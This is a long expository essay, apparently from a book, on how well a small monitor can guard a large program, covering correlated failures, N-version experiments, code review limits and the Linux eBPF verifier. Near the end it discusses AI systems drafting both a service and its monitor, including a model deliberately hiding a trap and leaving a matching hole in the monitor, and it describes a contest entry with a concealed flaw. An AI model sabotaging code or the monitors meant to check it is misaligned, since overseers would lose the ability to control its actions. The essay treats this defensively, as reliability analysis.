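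The payments gatekeeper has the same problem with content. Suppose a shopper pays a bookshop €1,240 for order 7731, but the payments service mixes up two records and instructs the gatekeeper to pay a garden centre instead. The garden centre is on the approved list, the amount is under both limits, and nobody has been paid for this order before. The payout also passes the rule that compares it with the bank's record, because the bank did receive €1,240 for order 7731, so the gatekeeper signs the transfer.

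Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a condition that explains why. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories, *obs*(*h*) what the monitor observes of *h*, and *b*(*h*) the correct answer. A monitor can always give the correct answer only if

*obs*(*h*) = *obs*(*h′*) implies *b*(*h*) = *b*(*h′*), for all possible *h* and *h′*

The transfer is correct if the garden centre sold order 7731 and wrong if the bookshop sold it. The gatekeeper receives the same payee, amount, order number and bank record in both cases, so no rule that uses only these facts can tell them apart. The gatekeeper could refuse all such transfers, but that would block the correct ones too.

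The company can add the missing fact by having the bank record which shop each shopper paid and send that record straight to the gatekeeper. One more rule could then require the payee to match the selling shop. But if the payments service told the bank which shop was selling, both records could contain the same mix-up. As Ferrando says of AI agents, a model's statement that somebody has approved an action isn't evidence of approval.

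Catching other mistakes requires other facts. To check a refund, the gatekeeper would need data on whether the customer returned the goods, and to check a discount it would need the shop's contract. Each addition makes the gatekeeper more like the program it guards, which is why Hu and colleagues require that it be able to observe, from where it sits, everything its rules depend on. At some point the company has to accept that the gatekeeper will sign some wrong transfers.

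### When limiting the worst outcome is enough

Defenders of monitors can accept all this and reply that a monitor only needs to limit the worst outcomes. A €1,240 payment to the wrong shop is a nuisance that staff can correct. The gatekeeper's job is to stop the payments service from emptying the company's account, which it can do without data on which shop sold what.

Ferrando proves that a gatekeeper can guarantee such a limit if it has complete mediation, handles decisions and effects one at a time, and rejects every effect that would break the limit. The effect must also be blocked whenever the gatekeeper rejects it or fails. The proof resembles the argument for Sha's recoverable region. The day's total starts below the ceiling, and no transfer the gatekeeper signs can take it above.

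Schneider says that most requirements in safety-critical systems are safety properties, and sees no obstacle to enforcing them there with monitors.

The reply works only if the harm builds up in something the gatekeeper can measure and the company can survive the maximum harm the gatekeeper allows. Suppose the service starts sending every payout to the wrong shop, and the first complaints take three days to reach someone who can stop it. The daily ceiling limits the misdirected money to €1.5 million over those days. That is enough protection if the company can recover most of the money and survive losing the rest. If complaints took a month, the same ceiling would allow €15 million, so it protects the company only if somebody also notices the mistakes in time.

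A limit on a robot arm's force works in a similar way. If the arm can't push hard enough to injure anyone, the monitor doesn't need to track where people are standing. The limit is useful even when the rest of the software has badly wrong information about the room. But a sharp tool at the end of the arm could make the permitted force dangerous, just as Ariane 4's assumptions became dangerous in Ariane 5. Somebody has to reconsider the limit whenever the machine or its use changes.

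The reply fails when a single permitted action can do unacceptable harm. A hospital program might prescribe a normal dose of a drug to a patient who is allergic to it, and a maximum-dose rule would allow the prescription. To prevent that, the monitor needs the patient's allergy record from a source the large program can't corrupt. The reply also fails when the harm comes from something the program doesn't do, such as leaving an urgent test result unsent.

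## Whether the large program and its monitor fail together

A ceiling on losses protects the payments company only if the monitor enforces it at the moment the payments service goes wrong. Suppose each of them fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is any occasion that calls for a correct response. The chance that both fail on the same demand is

P(both fail) = P(service fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the service has failed)

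The last term is also 1/1,000 only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of the service makes a failure of the monitor neither more nor less likely. In that case, there is one joint failure in a million demands.

Suppose instead that 5% of each program's failures have a cause that always defeats both, such as the ambiguous page in the bank's manual about cents and euros. Joint failures then arise in two ways:

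- A shared cause defeats both programs on 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 of demands, or 50 in a million.
- Unrelated faults happen to coincide on 0.00095 × 0.00095 ≈ 0.0000009 of demands, or about one in a million.

The total is about 51 in a million, or one in 20,000. It would hardly change if the company removed every fault that the monitor doesn't share with the service.

### Inputs that are hard for everybody

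Two programs can fail together even if their authors never meet and never read the same ambiguous page. Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on demand *x* if a randomly chosen team wrote it to a given specification. Two teams that work separately both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all demands, this gives

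P(both fail) = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands. Unless all demands are equally hard, the variance is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities.

For example, suppose that 1% of payouts involve a refund in a second currency. The service and the monitor each independently mishandle a tenth of these refunds and get everything else right, so each fails on one payout in 1,000. Both fail on one payout in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their individual failure rates. The joint rate is this high because the service fails only on these refunds, and the monitor fails on a tenth of them.

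Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that work by different methods, so that each program has its own pattern of difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the result as

P(both fail) = *a* × *b* + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *a* and *b* are the two programs' failure rates, and the last term is the covariance of their difficulties. It is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both programs, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the monitor handled every refund correctly but mishandled a tenth of the payouts made just before midnight, which are a different 1% of all payouts. The covariance would then be minus one in a million, which cancels the product of *a* and *b*, so the two programs would never fail together.

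If the monitor does a different job from the large program, the two might therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But the company would have to know the covariance to claim this, and Littlewood and Rushby say it is typically unknown and hard to estimate.

Testing can't easily show whether the program and its monitor fail together, either. To be 95% confident that joint failures are rarer than one in a million demands, the company would have to observe about three million demands in a row without a joint failure. If a demand came every ten minutes, that would take 57 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates aircraft need. They also find the subjective arguments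 for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Some supporters claimed that each version would need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

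Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes, works out whether 15 geometric conditions hold, and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each had 15 data sets with the right answers for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student.

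Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a well-tested 28th version. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on just under 1%.

On 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. At least three programs failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from Irvine also failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

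About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared two angles by comparing the angles' cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gave wrong answers in borderline cases at the limited precision the experiment required. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

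Neither mistake came from an ambiguity in the specification, which other researchers had already used and corrected. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, about the size of the payments company's monitor. But all 27 did the same job, while a monitor does a smaller and different job from the program it guards, so we can't assume that the two would show the same tenfold excess of joint failures. Knight and Leveson say their result may not hold for other applications.

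### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They said the experiment had tested a casual classroom process instead of the real method, because the problem was small, the acceptance tests were too few, and the programmers followed no set procedure. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. In his own group's study, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

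Knight and Leveson answered their critics in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs in their experiment had failed on average seven times in 10,000 inputs, a lower rate than in any of the UCLA experiments that had published one. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no such experience.

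They also argued that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because a vote is defeated when two programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. The UCLA group had published no test of whether failures coincided.

A larger experiment led by NASA is the best answer to the charge of casual work. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs with a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and one of his former students took part. Knight and Leveson report that the NASA group also had to reject the hypothesis that the programs fail independently, which it examined in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

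A separate second program can still be well worth having, although the experiments rule out multiplying the two programs' failure rates. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs that voted failed about four times in 100,000 inputs, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. With independent failures, the rate would have been about one in a million. For the NASA programs, the improvement was a factor of 30. Airbus has long used separately written programs in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby noted in 2012 that those systems had apparently had no critical failure in an enormous number of flight hours.

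### Checks that programmers added to the same programs

A monitor checks another program's work without repeating it. Leveson, Knight and two colleagues tested something closer to this in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). They asked 24 programmers to write checks that would detect errors in eight of the launch programs as they ran. The programmers first wrote checks from the specification alone, then each read one of the programs and added more checks to it.

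The programmers differed greatly in how well they did this. Some checks could have caught an error but were in the wrong place in the program. Many others reported errors that didn't exist, and adding the checks introduced new faults into some of the programs. Even so, the checks exposed faults that comparing 28 versions on a million inputs had missed, because they could examine intermediate values as well as final answers.

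The checks based only on the specification were less effective than those that also drew on the code. This makes it harder to keep a monitor separate from the large program, because people who study the program before writing the monitor will find more places where it can go wrong but may also absorb its assumptions. A reasonable compromise is for them to write the rules before they see the program, then use its code only to look for gaps.

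### A monitor that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities when one of the two programs is very simple. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down its reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was fault-free. The other is hard-wired and does much less, so its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

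They call such a system "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs, leaving aside broken hardware. Applied to the payments company, the argument goes like this:

1. Let *a* be the probability that the payments service fails on a given demand, and *q* the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail.
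2. If the service does its job, no harm follows, whatever the state of the monitor.
3. If the service fails and the monitor is perfect, the monitor stops the harm.
4. Harm therefore requires that the service fails and the monitor is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the service.
5. The probability of harm is then at most *a* × *q*.

The multiplication in the last step is valid because the monitor's imperfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. When the service fails on a refund in two currencies, the refund is probably a hard one, so a faulty monitor is more likely than usual to fail on it too. But the refund's difficulty doesn't affect whether the monitor's 1,000 lines contain a fault, so the covariance has no counterpart here.

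If the service fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability of harm is at most one in 100,000 per demand. The one in 100 is the chance that the monitor has a flaw, not the share of dangerous requests it misses. There is a 99 in 100 chance that it misses none, and the calculation assumes that a flawed monitor misses all of them.

A company can't claim a low *q* just because its monitor is short. The 27 student programs were no longer than a monitor and had all passed 200 tests, but 21 of them failed at least once in the million tests. If those programs are any guide, *q* for ordinary careful work is at least 0.78, and multiplying by 0.78 achieves almost nothing. The comparison is somewhat harsh because Knight and Leveson counted an error in any of 241 results as a failure, and most of those results were intermediate. Littlewood and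 Rushby expect a strong claim to rest on mathematical proof, extreme simplicity or preferably both. They consider values of *q* between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assigning such numbers.

Their argument also requires replacing the whole monitor if testers find a single fault while evaluating the finished version, because the claim of perfection no longer holds. A company that repairs its monitor every few weeks is relying on an ordinary failure rate, and faces all the difficulties of covariance between the monitor's failures and the large program's.

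### Misunderstandings at the top

A perfect monitor still enforces the wrong thing if people misunderstood what it should do. Littlewood and Rushby treat this separately. Let *C* be the probability that the two programs share a mistake about the requirements or some other common fault. They again assume the worst, which is that such a fault defeats both programs on every demand:

P(harm) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *q*

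If *C* is one in 100,000, *a* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 100, the total is about two in 100,000. Suppose engineers then make the large program ten times more reliable and cut the probability that the monitor is imperfect from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The product of *a* and *q* falls from one in 100,000 to one in 100 million, but the total falls only to about one in 100,000, because *C* has not changed. Britain's nuclear regulations recommend claiming a probability no lower than one in 100,000 for common causes, however good the evidence is.

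The probabilities *a* and *q* are uncertain, and the doubts about them may be linked. If the service fails in a test because somebody misread the bank's manual, an assessor will also trust the monitor less. Littlewood and Povyakalo give a rule for this problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. As Littlewood and Rushby explain it, the rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. Somebody who is 95% sure that *a* is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for *q*, can be 85% sure that the product is below one in 100 million. The rule works however closely the doubts are linked.

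### When the monitor acts for no reason

So far, harm has required something to go wrong in the large program. A needless stop requires only a fault in the monitor, so there is no second probability to multiply by. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess the two kinds of failure separately and add their costs. For each kind,

expected loss per year ≤ cost × (*M* + *F* × *q*)

*M* is the yearly rate of failures from parts that the two programs share, such as a sensor. For missed dangers, *F* is how often the large program does something dangerous. For needless stops, it is how often the monitor would stop things needlessly if it had a fault of that kind. The monitor also has a separate *q* for each kind of failure. In an invented example for the payments company:

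| | Missed danger | Needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| *F*, per year | 2 | 12 |
| *q* | 1% | 10% |
| *M*, per year | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| Expected number per year | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| Cost of each | €2,000,000 | €20,000 |
| Expected loss per year | €50,000 | €30,000 |

Without the monitor, the two dangerous events a year would cost €4 million, far more than the expected loss of €80,000 with it. But if each needless stop cost more than about €2.6 million, the company would be better off with no monitor. Where a needless stop is very costly, Littlewood and Rushby want strong evidence that the monitor won't cause one, and they suggest a *q* as low as one in a million if nothing else limits the risk. This requirement can be looser if testing shows that even a faulty monitor would seldom act without cause.

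A monitor can also act needlessly without having a fault. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled several times. A monitor meant to detect a failed data connection treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of false data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection as designed, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were fighting for control. Littlewood and Rushby say there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor if its rule is a poor indicator of the danger. A better rule might not have been available, so they think the aircraft's designers should have considered a different architecture.

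Attempts to avoid needless alarms can also make two safeguards fail together. In February 2005, two of the four engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge. It generated the right commands for the pumps but could no longer send them.

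A separate unit measured the fuel and raised a low-level warning. The aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that unit unless both fuel computers had failed, and it still counted one of them as working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensor data. The same mistaken definition of a healthy computer put the wrong fuel computer in charge and suppressed the warning. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The investigators recommended letting the separate unit always trigger the warning.

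Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. A wrong distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight, and checking for one seems unlikely to cause false alarms. Like Leveson, they would take a monitor's rules from the hazards of the whole system, not from the large program's detailed requirements.

### When AI systems write both programs

N-version programming was expensive when people had to write every version. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started to generate many programs from the same specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A company could have one AI system write its payments service and another write the monitor, but the two programs would fail independently only to the extent that the models behind them make different mistakes.

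There is evidence that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

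The 60% doesn't estimate how often AI-written programs would fail together, because those tests mostly used exam questions and two programs can fail on the same input without producing the same wrong output. OpenAI's test of its own code reviewer is closer to the case of a monitor. The reviewer found fewer of the known faults in Codex's code than in people's code, which also suggests shared blind spots, though Codex's faults may simply have been harder to find. Until somebody measures joint failures directly, a company has no good reason to assume the shared fraction is near zero, and even the 5% in the opening example may be too low.

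How much damage AI authorship does depends on which part the AI system drafts. In the payments example, the bank's manual leaves it unclear whether amounts are in cents or euros:

- If an AI system drafts the monitor's code from the manual, it may choose cents, as the author of the service did. A reviewer who has asked the bank can still spot the error in the code.
- If it also drafts the tests, they will require the monitor to treat 9,000 as €90. The faulty monitor passes every one of them, and the reviewer may take that as confirmation.
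- If it drafts the specification, people may check everything else against a document that contains the mistake. Even a machine-checked proof will then establish that the monitor does the wrong thing without fail.

In the formula with *C*, an AI system lowers *q* by writing better code and proofs, but raises *C* if it interprets the requirements for both programs. If *C* rose to one in 1,000, the probability of harm would also be about one in 1,000, however well people had proved the monitor's code. Letting AI systems write proofs, which a proof checker can reject, is therefore safer than letting them decide what the rules mean.

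Even human-written tests are a weak defence against shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They think people who write tests probably overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Using a model from another supplier, as a telecommunications engineer recommended for guardrails, should help with mistakes peculiar to one model, but it won't help if the manual is misleading. A model that deliberately hid a trap in the payments service and also drafted the monitor could leave a matching hole in the monitor. No failure rate applies to such sabotage, and the company has to keep the model that wrote the service away from the monitor entirely.

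### Shared compilers, libraries and data

Programs by different authors may still run the same code. A shared compiler is a fairly mild example, because a compiler bug usually affects only certain patterns of instructions that the two programs may not both contain. A shared library is more dangerous, because both programs call the same function with the same input and get the same wrong answer.

Suppose the service and the gatekeeper both use the same library to read amounts of money. A German invoice gives an amount as "12.500", which means twelve thousand five hundred in Germany. The library reads the full stop as a decimal point and returns 12.5, so the service treats this as a small payment. The gatekeeper compares 12.5 with its limit of €10,000, approves the request and signs the original text, and the bank pays €12,500. The gatekeeper's own code contains no error for a reviewer to find.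 If the company required every request to give the amount as a whole number of cents, the gatekeeper could work without the library.

A shared data feed can have the same effect. The service gets its exchange rates from one supplier. Suppose a shopper has paid ¥16,300 for an order when a euro is worth 163 yen, so the shop should get €100 before fees. The supplier mistakenly reports 16.3 yen to the euro, and the service requests a payout of €1,000. The gatekeeper has the bank's record of ¥16,300, but if it converts this with the same feed, it also gets €1,000 and approves. A second supplier would help, unless both buy their rates from the same source. It would be better still if the bank reported the euro amount it had credited, because the gatekeeper would then need no exchange rate.

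Littlewood and Rushby mention a similar case from aviation, an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The software meant to filter out false sensor readings used a poor method, and no differently written program backed it up. Two separately written controllers that use the same filtered reading will make the same mistake when that reading is wrong.

Sharing a component can still be the right choice. A widely used encryption library has probably been scrutinized more than anything the company could write, and an in-house replacement would add faults of its own. In the formula for expected loss, a shared library adds to *M* and an in-house one may raise *q*, so the company has to judge which increase is smaller.

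### What "separately written" has to mean

For the payments monitor, a claim that it was written separately should satisfy five conditions:

- Its authors derived each rule from a harm the company wants to prevent, and settled any doubt about its meaning with the bank. They did not take the rules from the service's documentation or code.
- No person or AI model that wrote the service also wrote the monitor's specification, rules or tests.
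- Every figure that a rule uses reaches the monitor by a route that the service can't alter and doesn't depend on.
- The company has a list of everything the two programs still share, down to the compiler and the clock, with a reason for sharing each item.
- No failure of the service, and no automatic judgement that the service is healthy, can silence the monitor.

Meeting these conditions makes shared failures less likely, but it doesn't show how many remain. To estimate that, staff can record whether the monitor stops each request from the service that breaks one of its rules. If it stops 59 such requests with unrelated causes and misses none, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of the service's real failures. Staff also have to look for misses in the bank's statements and the shops' complaints, because the monitor has no record of dangers it failed to recognise.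 Invented faults are a poor substitute for real ones, because the monitor's authors will leave out whatever they didn't think of when they wrote the rules.

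## Whether people can really check the small program

The calculation for a "possibly perfect" monitor is useful only if *q*, the probability that the monitor contains a fault, is small. In experiments, reviewers miss many of the faults in programs shorter than the payments company's 1,000-line monitor. The company therefore can't assume that *q* is small just because its employees have read every line.

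### Reading speed and missed faults

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises people to review about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, and to read fewer than 500 lines an hour. Reviewers in that industry case study found fewer faults per line when they reviewed more code at once. But the larger changes may have contained fewer faults per line to begin with, so these limits are rules of thumb.

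Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recorded 29 developers reviewing programs of 75 to 528 lines. Without AI help, a review took 42 minutes on average. The programs averaged about 250 lines, so the developers read roughly 360 lines an hour. The researchers had planted 48 faults across the programs, and in the typical review the developer found half of the faults planted in that program. About three in ten of the planted faults made a program do the wrong thing, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or a misleading comment.

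Inspecting the design as well as the code seems to help. IfSQ's *Code Inspection Powers Up Testing Strategies*, a second-hand summary of older studies, says design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70% of faults.

Estimating how many faults remain also requires a starting number of faults. The 27 launch programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment still had a total of 45 faults after passing their tests, or roughly two to five per 1,000 lines. The table is based on an assumed rate of three per 1,000 lines.

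| | Million-line program | 1,000-line monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time at 500 lines an hour | 2,000 hours | 2 hours |
| Reading time at 200 lines an hour | 5,000 hours | 5 hours |
| Faults before the review | 3,000 | 3 |
| Faults left if reviewers find 50% | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| Faults left if reviewers find 70% | 900 | 0.9 |
| Chance that no fault is left | Practically zero | 22% to 41% |

The last row assumes that faults are scattered at random, so if *n* faults are expected to remain, the chance that there are none is e⁻ⁿ.

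Ten people who each read for four hours a day could read a million lines once in ten weeks. Lucent Technologies inspected software on a similar scale. A typical release of its 5ESS telephone switch had half a million new or changed lines and could require about 1,500 inspections, each by four, five or more people. But AI systems would have changed much of the million-line program before the ten weeks were over. Reading the monitor takes five hours, so it is practical for several people to each read it twice.

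Even with the better detection rate, the monitor is more likely than not to contain a fault after the review. Reviewers would have to find about 99.7% of the faults to bring *q* down to one in 100, far more than they found in any of these studies.

The estimate is better for the dozen lines of rules. At three faults per 1,000 lines, they would contain 0.036 faults on average, and a review that found half would leave a *q* of about 2%. But that fault rate may be too low for these lines, which are unusually dense. The plain-English rules didn't mention negative amounts, simultaneous requests or power failures, so a programmer who followed them literally could easily have made three mistakes in twelve lines. The main benefit of a small monitor may be that the company can check it with stronger methods than reading.

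### Looking for security faults

Reviewers also miss faults when they are looking only for security problems. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

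In a later online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They found the fault much more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. Some who had missed it found it after a prompt, but many still couldn't.

These results suggest that a monitor has an advantage besides being short. Its reviewers can look for specific attacks. For example, they can ask whether any request could get a transfer above €10,000 signed or one order paid twice. Nobody could write such a short list of questions for the whole payments service.

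Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* examined 159,254 reviews of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. It found that files with more reviewers were more often vulnerable, perhaps because risky files attract more reviewers. Reviewers who had fixed security faults before did help. The company would therefore do better to choose one or two people with that experience than to have ten people sign off.

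Deliberate faults are harder still to find. In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) describe a demonstration voting machine of about 2,000 lines of code that they used in a course at Rice University. People could easily introduce faults into it, and auditors had difficulty finding them.

The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write short, innocent-looking programs that concealed a deliberate flaw. In 2008 the task was to black out part of a picture in a way that let somebody recover the hidden part. The winning program used pictures that store brightness as text and replaced every digit in the blacked-out area with a zero. A bright "255" became "000" and a dark "7" became "0". Both display as black, but the number of zeros reveals roughly how bright each point was. A reviewer who checked only that the area turned black would have approved the program.

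If an AI system drafts the monitor, its reviewers can't assume that every fault is an honest mistake. Keeping the code short makes a deliberate flaw harder to hide but doesn't rule one out.

### Reviewing with AI help

The company could also ask an AI system to review the monitor. Tufano and colleagues gave some of their developers a review by GPT-4 as a starting point. That review had found 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers kept most of its comments. But they found hardly any faults that GPT-4 had missed, so their final reviews contained half of the planted faults, the same share as developers who worked alone. They concentrated on the places GPT-4 had flagged, and their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the other group.

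A third group got reviews that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written these reviews but told the developers that an AI system had. The developers typically kept every comment, which was right here but would be dangerous if the list were incomplete. Neither kind of help saved time. Reviews took 56 or 57 minutes on average with help and 42 minutes without it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

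GPT-4 is outdated, and a current model would probably find more problems. People who start from a very good review have even less reason to search elsewhere, so it matters more whether they read the AI review before or after inspecting the code. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code first, then use the AI review as a further check.

A second review by a language model can find problems that human reviewers missed. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT identified only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

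Telling reviewers that an AI system wrote the code may not make them check it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label attributing them to an invented AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements didn't indicate a more thorough review. The researchers didn't measure whether participants found more faults. Fourteen participants used the prompt printed in the label, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Developers of a monitor could give reviewers the same kind of help by stating above each rule the harm it should prevent.

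AI help doesn't seem to solve the problem of volume either. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which engineers took longer over reviews when they could see AI-written fixes for their own comments, because they felt obliged to check the fixes too. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up.

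In the open-source AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the rate at which people comment on AI-assisted changes had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early 2024 level. The rate for other changes had fallen to 46%. A monitor that changes twice a year would give its reviewers far fewer changes to review, but only if it stays small and stable.

### The checker inside Linux that kept growing

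The eBPF verifier started with a narrow purpose and has grown for years. eBPF lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. These programs run with the kernel's powers, so the verifier first checks that each one uses memory safely and always finishes.

The verifier grew from 7,306 lines in March 2019 to 17,904 in April 2023, according to *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023). In 2026 its maintainers moved about 8,000 lines into separate files, leaving 20,000 in the original file (*History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/check_btf.c*). At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 15 hours to read the 2019 version and 56 hours to read the 28,000 lines of 2026.

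In *Merge branch 'bpf-split-verifier-c'*, Starovoitov told the other developers that "the diff is impossible to review over email", even though the change, which split up a file, consisted almost entirely of moved lines. He added that they should have split the file long ago.

Much of the growth came from new features. *SafeBPF* (2024) explains that the verifier had to cover a growing set of them and that it has no formal specification, which makes it hard to prove correct. The need to limit false alarms also added to the growth, because a more precise verifier requires more code. No program can decide correctly for every other program whether it is safe, so the verifier has to reject some safe ones. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) points out that an overly cautious verifier would reject a large share of valid programs.

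The verifier's users also rearrange correct programs until it accepts them. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes how developers of Cilium, a networking project, changed a correct program to avoid a known verifier bug that was still unfixed in some kernel versions.

Publicly reported vulnerabilities for 2010 to 2023 include 56 related to eBPF, most of them in the verifier. That number partly reflects how many researchers look for faults there, but a mistake in the verifier can let a malicious program into the kernel.

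Other faults lie outside what the verifier checks. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine kinds of bug in programs that the verifier had accepted. One program, filetop, always copied 4,096 bytes from the kernel, even when the text there was shorter. The verifier could confirm that the destination had room for 4,096 bytes, but it had no information about where the text ended. The program therefore also copied neighbouring memory, which contained addresses the kernel hides to make attacks harder. Developers have since fixed eight of the nine bugs.

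Several groups have tried to stop the verifier's growth by moving work out of it. In proof-carrying BPF, a program outside the kernel does the difficult work of finding proofs, and the kernel only checks them, as in Necula and Lee's design. The proof checker should be simple enough to trust, but *Keel* (2026) described such checkers in formal logic and found 13 previously unknown bugs in the kernel's checker. An attacker could have used some of them to forge a certificate for an unsafe program.

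The payments monitor has an easier task than the verifier. It checks one transfer at a time and doesn't have to predict what a program will do, so it doesn't have to grow to 28,000 lines. But it would face similar pressure to grow. A furniture shop that is owed €14,000 would ask for an exception to the limit, and so would a shop that needs two payouts for one order. Each exception would be reasonable by itself, but would add a few lines for reviewers to read.

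Suggestions from AI reviewers might add to the program's size and complexity. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones.

### The code that nobody counted

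The monitor's 1,000 lines are a small part of its trusted base. If the monitor runs on ordinary Linux, the company's employees have read less than one line in 10,000 of the code they trust. Besides the operating system and the compiler, the trusted base includes the program that reads the bank's files and, if the company writes its rules in a special policy language, the interpreter for that language.

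Real checkers vary greatly in this respect:

| Checker | The part meant for scrutiny | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 24 rules, with lists of protected files and permitted addresses | The translator of system calls and the host's entire operating system kernel |
| eBPF verifier | About 28,000 lines | The rest of the Linux kernel |
| Rust compiler in place of the eBPF verifier | About 1.6 million lines, including Rust's other tools | Whoever approves and signs the programs, and the Linux kernel |
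| seL4 | 10,000 to 12,000 lines, mostly proved | Start-up code and hardware |
| Lean's proof checker | A few thousand lines | The wording of the theorem, and the computer that runs the checker |

The figure for Rust comes from *SafeBPF*, which considers a proposal to drop the verifier and rely on the Rust compiler's checks. Kernel developers would no longer have to maintain the verifier, but the trusted base would grow.

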